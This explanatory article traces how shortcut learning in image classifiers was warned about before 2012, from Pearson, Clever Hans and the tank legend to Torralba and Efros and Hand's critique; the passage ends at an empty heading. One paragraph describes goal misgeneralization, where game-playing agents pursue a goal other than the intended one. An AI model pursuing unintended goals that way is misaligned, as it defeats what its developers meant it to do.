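# Why known spurious-correlation risks changed little in machine-learning practice before prominent failures

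## What a spurious correlation is and how a model comes to rely on one

A spurious correlation is an association in data that does not come from the relation of interest, and that may therefore vanish or reverse in new conditions. Statisticians introduced the idea mainly to warn against inferring causes from figures. It matters just as much in machine learning, where programs derive their rules from examples, because such a program can use any association in those examples. If it relies on a spurious one, it can score very well on the usual test and then fail when people use it elsewhere.

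### Where spurious correlations come from

Two quantities are correlated when a change in one tends to go with a change in the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an everyday example: as the temperature in Montréal falls, fewer people drink their morning coffee outdoors. In this case, the cold causes the change in behavior. In a spurious correlation, the pattern comes from something else, usually chance, a common cause, or how the sample was gathered.

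Chance is the simplest source of spurious correlations. If you compare enough pairs of quantities in a small enough sample, some will move together by coincidence. In Bell and Wang's illustration, air quality seems to follow the phases of the moon, but the pattern disappears in a new sample.

Collecting more data does not remove a correlation produced by a common cause. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study which finds that people without gum disease own more bookshelves. The samples are large and representative, and the result recurs every year, but owning bookshelves does not prevent gum disease. Wealthier and better-educated people tend to own more books and get more dental care, so social position affects both bookshelf ownership and gum health. Epidemiologists call this confounding.

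Selection can create a correlation where the wider population has almost none. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that admits pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are nearly unrelated among children in general but strongly negatively correlated among the school's pupils, because a pupil who is weak in class probably got in through sport.

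Spurious correlations can still be useful for prediction. Bashir and colleagues point out that yellow fingertips help to predict gum disease because they are a sign of smoking, so a dentist who only wants a forecast need not care that the stain itself is harmless. Griffith and colleagues add that confounding can improve a predictive model, provided the people it is applied to were selected from the population in the same way as the people in the sample. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved similarly that for a class of regression models, relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on new data from the training source. The trouble comes when the new data were selected differently or come from a different source. Machine-learning researchers, who mostly want predictions, have therefore drifted from the statistician's causal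 definition towards a practical one. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in future as it held in the past.

### How training selects a rule

A model, in machine learning, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, often many millions of them. Training means adjusting those numbers until the formula gives the right answers on a set of examples. For a program that names the animal in a photograph, each example is a photograph *x* with a label *y*, and the training procedure looks for the rule *f* that makes the average error over all *n* examples as small as it can:

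(1/*n*) × [ loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*xₙ*), *yₙ*) ]

where the loss is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer. The expression contains photographs and labels and nothing about why a label is correct. As Bell and Wang note, infinitely many rules can fit a fixed set of examples, and developers have only limited control over which one the procedure finds.

Developers normally check a model with a same-source test, in which they set aside a random part of the collected data before training and score the model on it afterwards. Because the split is random, both parts have roughly the same make-up, including details of lighting and scenery that nobody thought about. The data a model receives in use may have a different make-up, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned from a spurious correlation, that scores well on the same-source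 test but fails under a shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term.

### An invented example: cows and camels

The cows and camels in this example come from a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, and the figures are made up. A developer has 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In these photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, which leaves 250 cows on sand and 250 camels on grass.

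One possible rule labels a photograph "cow" if the background is green and "camel" if it is sandy, regardless of the animal. It labels 9,500 photographs correctly and gets the 500 with out-of-place animals wrong, so it scores 95%. Another rule uses only the animal's shape. It scores 93% because some animals are half hidden or face the camera, and its mistakes are equally common on grass and on sand. A procedure that minimises average error will select the background rule, and so will a developer who compares the two rules on held-out photographs from the same collection.

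Then somebody uses the model on other photographs.

| Test photographs | Animals on their usual background | Background rule | Shape rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same source as training | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Backgrounds mixed evenly | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| Backgrounds swapped | 5% | 5% | 93% |

The background rule's score is the share of animals that appear in their usual surroundings. It does no better than chance when backgrounds are evenly mixed, and far worse when they are swapped. The shape rule scores 93% in every case. Anyone who saw the whole table would choose the shape rule, but the same-source test provides only the top row.

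In this example, the model would gain nothing by using both cues instead of background alone. Suppose that each cue gives an answer with no degree of confidence, and that the two cues err independently. Background is right and shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.07 = 6.65% of photographs, while shape is right and background wrong in 0.05 × 0.93 = 4.65%. When the cues disagree, background is therefore more likely to be right, and a model that always follows it in those cases gives the same answers as one that uses background alone. Real models handle graded evidence and can end up using some mixture of the two cues, in which case they lose less than the table suggests.

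Accuracy is only part of the reason that models learn shortcuts. Ye, Zheng and colleagues emphasise in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) that ordinary training will favour a spurious feature if it tracks the label closely and is easier to learn than the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and position were equally good guides. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the layout changed.

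Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the developer wanted. If every future photograph came from the same collection, the background rule would be better by two points. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of water in the background of bird photographs, which is spurious if the goal is to classify birds by their bodies but relevant if the goal is to classify them by habitat.

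Real photographs show a milder version of the same pattern. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes pictures of cows on beaches that a commercial recognition service missed or labelled poorly, but the researchers did not train a classifier to tell cows from camels. Their experiment used photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at 20 fixed locations in the American Southwest. A model trained on images from ten of the locations misclassified 19% of other images from those locations and 41% of images from nine new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the gap. Scenery cannot be the whole explanation either. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The remaining gap may come from lighting and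 camera type, which also vary by location, or from the little background that a crop keeps.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more examples fixes a model that relies on a chance correlation, because a coincidence in 100 photographs is unlikely to survive in 100,000. But the link between cows and grass will persist, because cows graze on grass and photographers find them there. The next 100,000 photographs from the same source will show the same 95%.

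In the invented example, more data makes the problem worse. With 100 training photographs, the shape rule will score higher than the background rule in a little under a quarter of samples. With 10,000, the background rule's two-point lead is about six times the typical chance fluctuation, so the shape rule will almost never score higher. A larger sample makes it more likely that the better rule on this source scores higher, and here that is the background rule.

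Beery and colleagues tried something close to this with their cropped animal images. They trained on a quarter, then half, then all of the images from each training location. Accuracy at new locations rose from 80.6% to 83.0%, and then only to 83.4%. Geirhos and colleagues looked across many kinds of data and likewise concluded that opportunities for shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows.

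Data from different sources can help, because an unreliable correlation may vary between them. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of cows stand on green pasture in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. That difference is evidence that pasture is not part of being a cow. Pooling and shuffling the two sets hides the difference, so the developer has to keep them apart. A handful of sources may not be enough. Beery and colleagues found that accuracy at new locations barely changed when they increased the number of training locations from two to ten, and they expected the gap to narrow only with many more.

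### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

Machine-learning researchers have long used the term "overfitting" for when a model does well in training and badly afterwards because it has fitted the noise in its training sample. Noise here means details that happen to go with the labels in those examples and in no others. In the extreme case, a program memorises all of its training photographs and guesses at the rest, scoring 100% on the photographs it has seen and 50% on any others.

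A same-source test exposes this program but not the background rule, which scores 95% on both the training and held-out photographs. Geirhos and colleagues draw the same distinction between overfitted rules, which fail on new data from the same source, and shortcuts, which work on such data but fail on data from elsewhere. Bell and Wang observe that researchers often use "overfitted" more loosely, for any model that relies on correlations that break down at test time. The distinction matters because a developer can take the standard precautions against overfitting, a larger sample and a held-out test, and still ship a model that relies on the background rule.

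### The same fault in a system that acts

Some systems are trained to act, for instance by playing a game or steering a robot, and receive a reward in training, which is a numerical score for how well they do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an analogous fault, also called goal misgeneralization, in which such a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the reward itself favours behaviour the developers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports game-playing agents that ran to the place where a coin had always been and ignored the coin. It compares the fault directly to a classifier's use of unreliable features.

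Warnings about goal misgeneralization concern systems more capable than those agents, so heeding them means acting on a danger before it has done much visible harm. Developers of ordinary classifiers were once in a similar position. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that shortcut learning was not new and that parts of the field had identified many of its elements long before. Understanding the cow and camel example takes no mathematics beyond percentages. Yet for years the normal practice was to train a model on one dataset, test it on a randomly held-out part of the same dataset and publish the score.

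Several things may explain why knowledge of the danger did not change practice sooner. Perhaps the people who understood it best worked in another discipline. Perhaps the fault was so hard to see with the usual test that nobody noticed its effects, or careers depended on raising scores rather than questioning them. Many researchers may also have known about the danger but had no better method.

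## What had been warned before 2012, and how clearly

All of these explanations hold only if researchers had a warning they could have used. They had plenty of warnings, but the quality varied widely. The year 2012 is a natural dividing line because a deep neural network won the leading image-recognition contest that year by a wide margin, and the best-known failures came from the systems that followed.

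### Why old warnings look better than they were

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants read an account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who were told a supposed outcome rated it as more likely, based on the account, than those who were told none, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

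Old warnings can seem more specific than they were because readers who know what went wrong fill in the details. "Choose your training data carefully" is sound advice, and once a classifier turns out to have learned the background of its photographs, it reads like a prediction of that failure. It would fit wrong labels or too small a sample equally well.

Three questions help keep this in check. Did anyone warn of the problem before the failures? Did they describe the mechanism, a shortcut that passes a test drawn from the same source as the training data? Did they say what to do about it, such as which test to run or how to collect data? The answers have to come from what people said at the time.

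Another weakness of a warning that applies to every correlation is that anyone can use it against a true finding. According to The New Atlantis' *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion*, Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer and pointed out that apple imports were correlated with the divorce rate. Harford (2015), in *Cigarettes, damn cigarettes and statistics*, describes an expert witness who made a similar case to a US Senate committee in 1965, citing the correlation between storks' nests on Danish houses and babies born in them. That correlation arises because larger houses have room for more of both. Fisher and the witness were right about apples and storks, but smoking does cause lung cancer.

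### Pearson, Clever Hans and Simon

Karl Pearson, who gave correlation its standard formula, published a warning about "spurious correlation" in 1897. He was thinking of biologists, who often divide one measurement by another to allow for an animal's size. Take three lengths *x*, *y* and *z* that have nothing to do with each other. The ratios *x*/*z* and *y*/*z* will still tend to rise and fall together, because an unusually large *z* makes both of them small. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the standard deviations of *x*, *y* and *z*, each as a fraction of its mean. Pearson showed that, for small variations,

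correlation of *x*/*z* with *y*/*z* ≈ *c*² / √[(*a*² + *c*²)(*b*² + *c*²)]

If three unrelated lengths vary by the same percentage, dividing two of them by the third produces a correlation of one half between the ratios. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* taught students this result using measurements of three bones grouped at random. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) credits Pearson and Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since, so the warning dates from about the same time as those interpretations.

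Pearson's warning was early and exact, and a biologist could act on it by calculating how much correlation the division alone would produce. But it concerned an artefact of arithmetic, so it would not lead anyone to suspect a classifier of recognising cows by the grass, where the correlation is already in the photographs. Even in the field it addressed, the warning changed little. In 1986 the statistician John Aitchison expressed surprise that such eminent warnings had gone largely unheeded for so long. This is some evidence that a precise warning can fail to change practice even without benchmarks or competition for high scores.

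The case of Clever Hans is much closer to the machine-learning problem. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, whose report appeared in 1907, then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and in other tests he stopped the horse from seeing the questioner. In both cases the horse usually failed. It had been watching for a slight movement that people unintentionally made when the taps reached the right number.

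In every earlier demonstration of the horse Clever Hans, the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. This was like testing a model on data from the same source as its training data, so more demonstrations would not have revealed the problem. Pfungst described the mechanism and showed how to expose it by removing the suspected cue and testing again. But he was studying a horse, and machine-learning researchers only later made "Clever Hans" a common name for models that take shortcuts, so calling his report a warning to them relies a good deal on hindsight.

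Herbert Simon's *Spurious Correlation* (1954) treated the problem in general form. A correlation can look the same whether one quantity causes the other or both have a common cause. Simon argued that to tell these cases apart, the investigator has to add variables and equations, and make enough assumptions to work out the strength of each link. In the simplest case, this means checking whether the original correlation remains after accounting for a third variable.

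This can now easily be applied to animal photographs. Pictures and labels alone cannot establish that shape matters and grass does not, so somebody has to add outside information. Simon was writing for social scientists and did not draw that conclusion. He soon became one of the founders of artificial intelligence research and might have brought the idea into that field. But *Herbert Simon's Causality* reports that he moved away from his work on causality, which came to look like a technical contribution to econometrics.

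### The story of the tanks

The best-known warning about neural networks was a story. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US Army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with partly hidden tanks from photographs of woods without them. The network did well, even on pictures from each set that the researchers had kept out of training, but it failed completely on new photographs of the same woods. Someone finally noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one.

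The tank story illustrates a shortcut very well, especially because the network passed the same-source test, but it is probably false. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern, collects many versions and finds that almost every detail varies and that nobody cites an original report. Some versions are set in the 1960s and others in the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks may be American, Soviet or plywood. The network may have learned clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

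jefftk (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, caught the story hardening into fact. Hubert Dreyfus called it a "legend" in the 1992 article, but dropped that word from a nearly identical passage in a book of the same year.

The tank story most likely began as a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety writer who had repeated the story, and said it came from him. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had attended a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in pictures. He objected that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked. Gwern infers that the objection spread by word of mouth and people came to repeat it as fact.

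Gwern also suggests that the talk may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall, who built a system in 1962–63 to find tanks in aerial photographs and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. It is a guess that this was the project Fredkin heard about, and secrecy could have hidden a failure as easily as a success. But a 1962 study from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so the system would have had trouble learning the weather as the story requires.

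If Fredkin's memory is accurate, somebody publicly raised the right objection with neural-network researchers in the early 1960s, and they could have tested it. The objection survived as an anecdote, which was a poor warning for several reasons. People who retold it drew different lessons from it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network must resemble a human brain to generalise as people do. The programmer Neil Fraser, retelling it in 1998, took it to show that large networks are nearly impossible to understand. The chemists Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell advised readers in 1994 to choose training and test sets that cover all the relevant variation. In some versions the network fails on the first new pictures it is given, which, as Gwern notes, confuses a shortcut with overfitting.

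An anecdote also doesn't show how often the fault occurs or how much it reduces accuracy. Gwern makes this objection and adds that people who build diagnostic tools need real cases to test them on. Some existed, including a 1990s model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The tank story also lets its audience feel superior to the experts in it, as jefftk observes. Someone who laughs at the Army's mistake may not think to check their own photographs for the same problem.

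Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher whom Gwern quotes, knew the story and made the same mistake anyway. His team wanted to classify 54 kinds of insect. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, boxed by kind, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and their patterns differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image regions it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich called this "the oldest mistake in the book" and concluded that researchers should randomise the order of collection, a lesson the story tends to leave out. This is only one case, but it is a first-hand account, and it suggests that ignorance was not the whole problem.

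### Covariate shift and the contest of 2005

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a mathematical treatment of one kind of distribution shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. He called this covariate shift. His remedy was to weight each training example by how common its kind is in the new conditions, divided by how common it is in the training data:

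weight(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_training(*x*)

In the invented collection of cows and camels, 95% of the animals stand on their usual background. Suppose the developer expects an even mix of usual and unusual backgrounds in use. Each photograph with the usual background then gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each one with an unusual background gets 0.50/0.05, or 10. With these weights, the background rule scores 50% on the original photographs and the shape rule scores 93%, so the developer would correctly pick the shape rule.

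This was a real procedure with proofs behind it, and in 2009 an edited book, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gathered such work for machine-learning readers. But the developer has to know, at least roughly, what the new conditions will be, and weighting cannot add a cow on sand if the collection has none. The theory also assumes that somebody already expects a shift, so it gives little help to a developer who has no idea that the model relies on grass.

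In 2006, the year the statistician David Hand questioned how much reported progress in classifiers was real, computer-vision researchers described the problem in their own data. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, a chapter by Ponce, Berg and colleagues, discussed the previous year's PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, in which programs had to determine whether a photograph contained a motorbike, a bicycle, a car or a person. The organisers provided two test sets. They drew the first at random from the pool of images that also supplied the training data. The programs did worse on the second, which the organisers gathered from new sources, including Google image search.

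To answer the chapter's question, "is it the object, or its background, which is recognized?", four of the researchers had separated the visual features on the object from those outside it. A classifier given only the background features could often identify the category in the first test set. It did much worse on the second, where it was close to guessing for bicycles.

That does not prove that ordinary classifiers depended on backgrounds, and the best results came from object features alone. But when the researchers trained a classifier on original images and tested it on images with shuffled backgrounds, its performance dropped drastically. Training on shuffled backgrounds made it more robust. Ponce and colleagues therefore advised training on varied backgrounds and cautioned that high scores on collections with simple backgrounds might not carry over to real photographs.

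This is the first of these warnings to identify the fault in current image classifiers by experiment and offer a practical response. In 2006, however, the contest's organisers dropped the test on images from new sources after only a year. They had introduced this second test set partly because the first had become too easy, and they solved that problem by collecting a larger and harder set of photographs. They split the new set once, half for development and half for testing, with approximately the same distribution of images and objects in each half.

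### Naming the dataset

One of the thirteen, Antonio Torralba, returned to the subject with Alexei Efros in 2011. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took twelve image datasets that researchers used for recognition and asked whether a program could tell which one a photograph came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, this would be very hard. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each dataset and tested it on 300 others from each. The best version named the right dataset 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, and it was still improving as they added training images. (Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the experiment in 2024 with modern networks, which did far better.)

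The datasets differed partly because their collectors wanted different scenes, some city streets and others countryside. So Torralba and Efros cropped out the cars from five of the datasets and repeated the test on those images alone. The classifier still named the source dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet tended towards racing cars.

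A recognisable style does no harm unless a classifier's performance depends on it. To measure that, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. Their measure was average precision, which rewards a classifier for ranking the pictures that contain a car above those that do not. A perfect ranking scores 100. These were the results for cars:

| Test images from | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset (average of five) |
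| --- | --- | --- |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL 2007 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

The average score roughly halved. Torralba and Efros said a drop of this size would take a method from first place in the PASCAL contest to one of the last. The drop ranged from under six points on LabelMe to more than 57 on Caltech-101, a dataset they said the field should have retired long ago.

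They cited the 2006 chapter for that last opinion. The chapter, which Torralba co-wrote, had said only that Caltech-101 might be nearing the end of its usefulness, as any dataset eventually does. Within five years, he was citing this cautious remark as a firm recommendation.

Each test had 50 pictures with cars and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would score about 5, not zero. Gwern takes a more optimistic view of the results, arguing that the classifiers must have learned something that carried over because no pairing of datasets drove performance to nearly zero. That is a fair reading of the average score, 27.5, but the classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 7.5 on SUN09, only slightly above chance.

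Accuracy can fall from one dataset to another for reasons other than shortcuts. Torralba and Efros pointed out that if the only cars in a training set are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable method will recognise a family saloon from the side. They also listed differences in how people photograph objects, how they label them, and which pictures they include as examples of "not a car". In discussing the last of these, they plainly described a shortcut. Nearly all pictures of boats show water, so a classifier may be relying on the water rather than the boat. They proposed pushing "the lazy classifier into doing the right thing" by training it on many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats.

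They tested part of this by taking the pictures without cars from all six datasets instead of one. The scores of car detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL fell by 16% to 20%, while those of detectors trained on the other three datasets changed little or improved. Checking whether a dataset had enough pictures without cars to rule out a shortcut would take huge amounts of labelled data, so they left that check for later.

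"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011) criticized the field for having "virtually no papers demonstrating cross-dataset generalization", though it named one encouraging exception, on pedestrian detection. It recommended that anyone creating a dataset run it through the paper's tests before release, draw images from several sources, and borrow negative examples from other datasets. It also suggested that researchers use benchmark scores as a sanity check instead of competing for first place.

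Graded on the three questions, the warnings compare as follows.

| Warning | Date | Described the mechanism? | Said what to do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson on ratios | 1897 | No, a different one | Yes, for ratios |
| Pfungst on Clever Hans | 1907 | Yes, in a horse | Yes: remove the cue and retest |
| Simon | 1954 | In general terms | In general terms |
| Tank story | 1960s as a question, 1992 in print | Yes, in the better versions | Seldom |
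| Shimodaira on covariate shift | 2000 | Partly | Yes, if the new conditions are known |
| Ponce and colleagues | 2006 | Yes, by experiment | Yes |
| Torralba and Efros | 2011 | Yes, among other causes | Yes |

People who built image classifiers first had a specific, practical warning in about 2006, so it is misleading to say that the field ignored a clear warning for a century. That still left about six years before 2012, a long time in a fast-moving field, and the warning came from well-known researchers writing about datasets that their colleagues used every day.

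### Who took it up

After the paper appeared, Torralba and Efros wrote on a web page that they had learned of "a few heroic efforts" to compare methods across datasets. They listed these papers and asked anyone they had missed to write in. A 2012 follow-up cites cross-dataset tests from 2010 by Florent Perronnin and colleagues, so at least two of these efforts predated the complaint.

That follow-up came largely from the same people. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, included both Torralba and Efros among their five authors. They tried to correct for the differences between datasets during training. Their classifier had one set of weights for each dataset, made up of a shared part and a correction:

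*w*ᵢ = *w*_shared + Δᵢ

The training procedure penalised large corrections, which encouraged the shared part to capture what the datasets had in common. They trained on three datasets and tested the shared part alone on a fourth, unseen one. Compared with pooling the three, this raised average precision by 2.8 points for deciding whether an object was in a picture and by 0.7 points for locating it.

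These gains are modest, and Khosla and colleagues described the method as a first step. They began the paper by calling dataset bias "now well-known in the computer vision community" and ended it by hoping that other researchers would start testing their methods across datasets.

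## The separation between statistics and machine learning

Torralba and Efros were writing for other computer-vision researchers. Statisticians had known for much longer that a sample can misrepresent the cases a model will be used on, but they published in their own journals and taught their own students. Perhaps the people who built classifiers never came across this work.

Researchers in one field can easily miss what another field already knows. Students learn the methods their teachers use. Researchers mostly read the journals and conference proceedings they publish in, and when they look further, they search for terms they already know. Even if they find a paper from another field, it can seem irrelevant if its author used data for a different purpose, such as estimating a drug's effect rather than labeling a photograph.

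### Breiman's two cultures

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), written by a statistician who had worked on both sides of the divide, is the best-known account of it. The paper describes two cultures of data analysis. People in the "data modeling" culture assume a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a straight-line relation plus random noise. They estimate the numbers in the formula and interpret them, for instance as the effect of experience on salary. People in the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the process as unknown. They look for any rule that predicts well and judge it by its accuracy on cases they kept out of training.

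Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture. The Stanford statistician Bradley Efron replied that the prediction culture, at least around Stanford, was "a lot bigger than 2%". Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant on problems such as forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles. When he told a prominent statistician in the late 1970s about decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

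In the mid-1980s, people outside statistics took up the algorithmic approach. Breiman described them as young computer scientists, physicists and engineers "plus a few aging statisticians". They worked on speech, handwriting and images. Their main yearly meeting was the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), and they had a journal called *Machine Learning*. Kass (2021) recalled in *The Two Cultures* that the computer scientists largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded anyway. Their success probably widened the gap, since someone whose neural network reads handwriting better than any statistician's formula has little reason to ask statisticians for advice.

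Breiman wanted statisticians to learn from machine-learning researchers, not the other way round. He complained that statisticians seldom checked whether their models predicted anything, and he recommended testing on held-out data. He also noted, in one sentence he did not expand on, that machine-learning theory assumed only that the data are independent draws from one unknown distribution. If future cases also come from that distribution, held-out data from the same source provide the right test.

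In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the British statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions "under quite different conditions from the data". His examples were the future course of a brain disease, variant CJD, in Britain and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by a tenth. Breiman quoted the passage and answered, "I agree." But he treated it as a difficulty for policy questions on which there is too little data, and went back to defending algorithms. Neither man applied the objection to the ordinary testing of classifiers, where shortcuts go unnoticed because the test assumes that conditions will stay the same.

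Breiman did not frame the dispute as one about causes either. The word "cause" appears in his article only in passing, for instance in a project on the causes of delay in criminal trials, although Judea Pearl (2020) recalled in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* that it did not appear explicitly. Breiman defined the scientific goal of data analysis as learning how nature associates inputs with responses, which does not exclude spurious associations such as the one between grass and cows.

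The statistician Maindonald worked out what Cox's objection meant for testing. Maindonald's *The Role of Models in Predictive Validation* argued that simple methods of checking predictions assume, often wrongly, that the data are a random sample of the cases people will apply the model to. Suppose a model predicts house prices. You can test it in the suburbs it was trained on with more houses from those suburbs, but to find out how well it works in a new suburb, you need a sample of suburbs, in principle with just one house from each.

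Maindonald gave figures from a survey of Australian pupils' attitudes to science. The variance between pupils in the same class was 3.05, and the variance between classes was 0.32. When predicting the average attitude in a new class of *n* pupils, the standard error is

√(0.32 + 3.05/*n*)

For a new class of 30, the standard error is 0.65. For 30 more pupils from a class already in the survey, the first term drops out and the standard error is 0.32. Someone who tested the predictions only on surveyed classes would therefore expect about half the error found in a new class. Beery and colleagues applied the same principle when they tested their wildlife classifier at new camera locations, though their paper did not come out until 2018.

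### Hand's argument

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London who also worked with banks, made the most direct challenge to classifier research. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006), he argued that the field's reported gains were smaller than they looked.

He began with how little room there was for improvement. Simple methods pick up the largest patterns in the data, which leaves less for complicated methods to find. Hand took ten standard datasets and compared the best published result on each with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes using a weighted sum of the measurements. On one dataset, always guessing the most common class gave an error rate of 76%. The old method brought this down to 8.3% and the best method to 1.4%, so the old one had achieved

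(76 − 8.3) / (76 − 1.4) ≈ 91%

of the possible improvement. Across the ten datasets, its share ranged from 85% to 100%.

Hand then questioned the assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, which he suspected was "more often incorrect than correct". One reason is what he called population drift. Customers change their behaviour when prices, products or the economy change. In data on bank loans, he found that a complicated classifier's lead over a simple one shrank as the customers changed.

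Another reason is that the sample may be selective from the start. A diagnostic rule might come from the patients of one hospital, where age, income, distance and severity of illness can all affect who seeks and receives treatment. These influences are unlikely to be the same at the next hospital. Hand accepted that selection based on the measurements in the model will not distort it if the model includes everything that helps to predict the disease and has the right mathematical form, but he thought it would take "a brave person" to claim that both conditions held.

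Hand distinguished these problems from overfitting, as Geirhos and colleagues later did for shortcuts. He concluded that you learn very little from a half-percentage-point improvement on held-out data if the population in use differs from the training data by enough to move error rates by several points. He added that class labels may be wrong, definitions of the classes may change, and researchers often know their own method better than its rivals. He granted that some advances were real, but wrote that "much of the purported advance may well be illusory".

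Hand wrote that researchers had studied sample selection intensively, especially in medical statistics and econometrics, but that it seemed not to have greatly concerned people working on classification methods, except in consumer lending. Six years later, computer scientists agreed with him. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) wrote that the problem had received substantially more attention in other domains than in machine learning.

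### Friedman's reply

The journal printed several responses, including *Comment* (Friedman, 2006) by the Stanford statistician Jerome Friedman, who had developed decision trees with Breiman. Friedman accepted nearly all of Hand's premises but rejected the conclusion. He agreed that newer methods bring smaller gains than older ones did, that the first evidence for a new method is often suspect, and that most new methods do nothing about drift, selective samples or bad labels. He thought people in the field underappreciated these points. But he concluded only that "low-lying fruit is often easier to gather", that researchers should test new methods more thoroughly, and that important work remained.

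Friedman also read Hand's table differently. In one comparison, the old method had an error rate of 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. Hand emphasized that the old method had achieved 91% of the possible improvement, while Friedman emphasized that it made nearly six times as many mistakes as the best one. He pointed out that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with the misdirected mail.

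Friedman also denied that older methods cope better with a changing population. Hand had argued that simple models are safer because they do not fit the training data too closely. Friedman replied that almost every modern method lets the user control this through regularization, making the model as simple as they like. He went further than Hand by warning that when the population may drift, the usual checks on held-out data become too optimistic and favour models that fit the training data too closely. A careful analyst should therefore choose a simpler model than the one that scores best on them.

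He wrote that academics tended to overlook the problems of unrepresentative training data, "although they are probably well known to most practitioners". He spent several lectures on such problems in his data-mining course, and he thought good representative data usually mattered more than the choice of classifier. He also expected less drift in science and engineering than in finance and consumer behaviour, because the underlying laws are more stable. He called the conclusion that there had been very little progress "at best premature".

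Friedman's remark about practitioners is a guess, since he wrote "probably" and offered no survey. If he was right, the important divide was between people who published classifiers and people who had to use them. Another respondent, Stine (2006), gave an example in *Comment* of how users discover a model's problems. He had helped build a model to predict which job applicants would succeed at a company. It passed the usual checks but was a disappointment. It took two years to learn which employees had done well, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also redesigned its application form to emphasise the questions the model used, so the answers probably no longer measured the same things.

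### Hand's rejoinder

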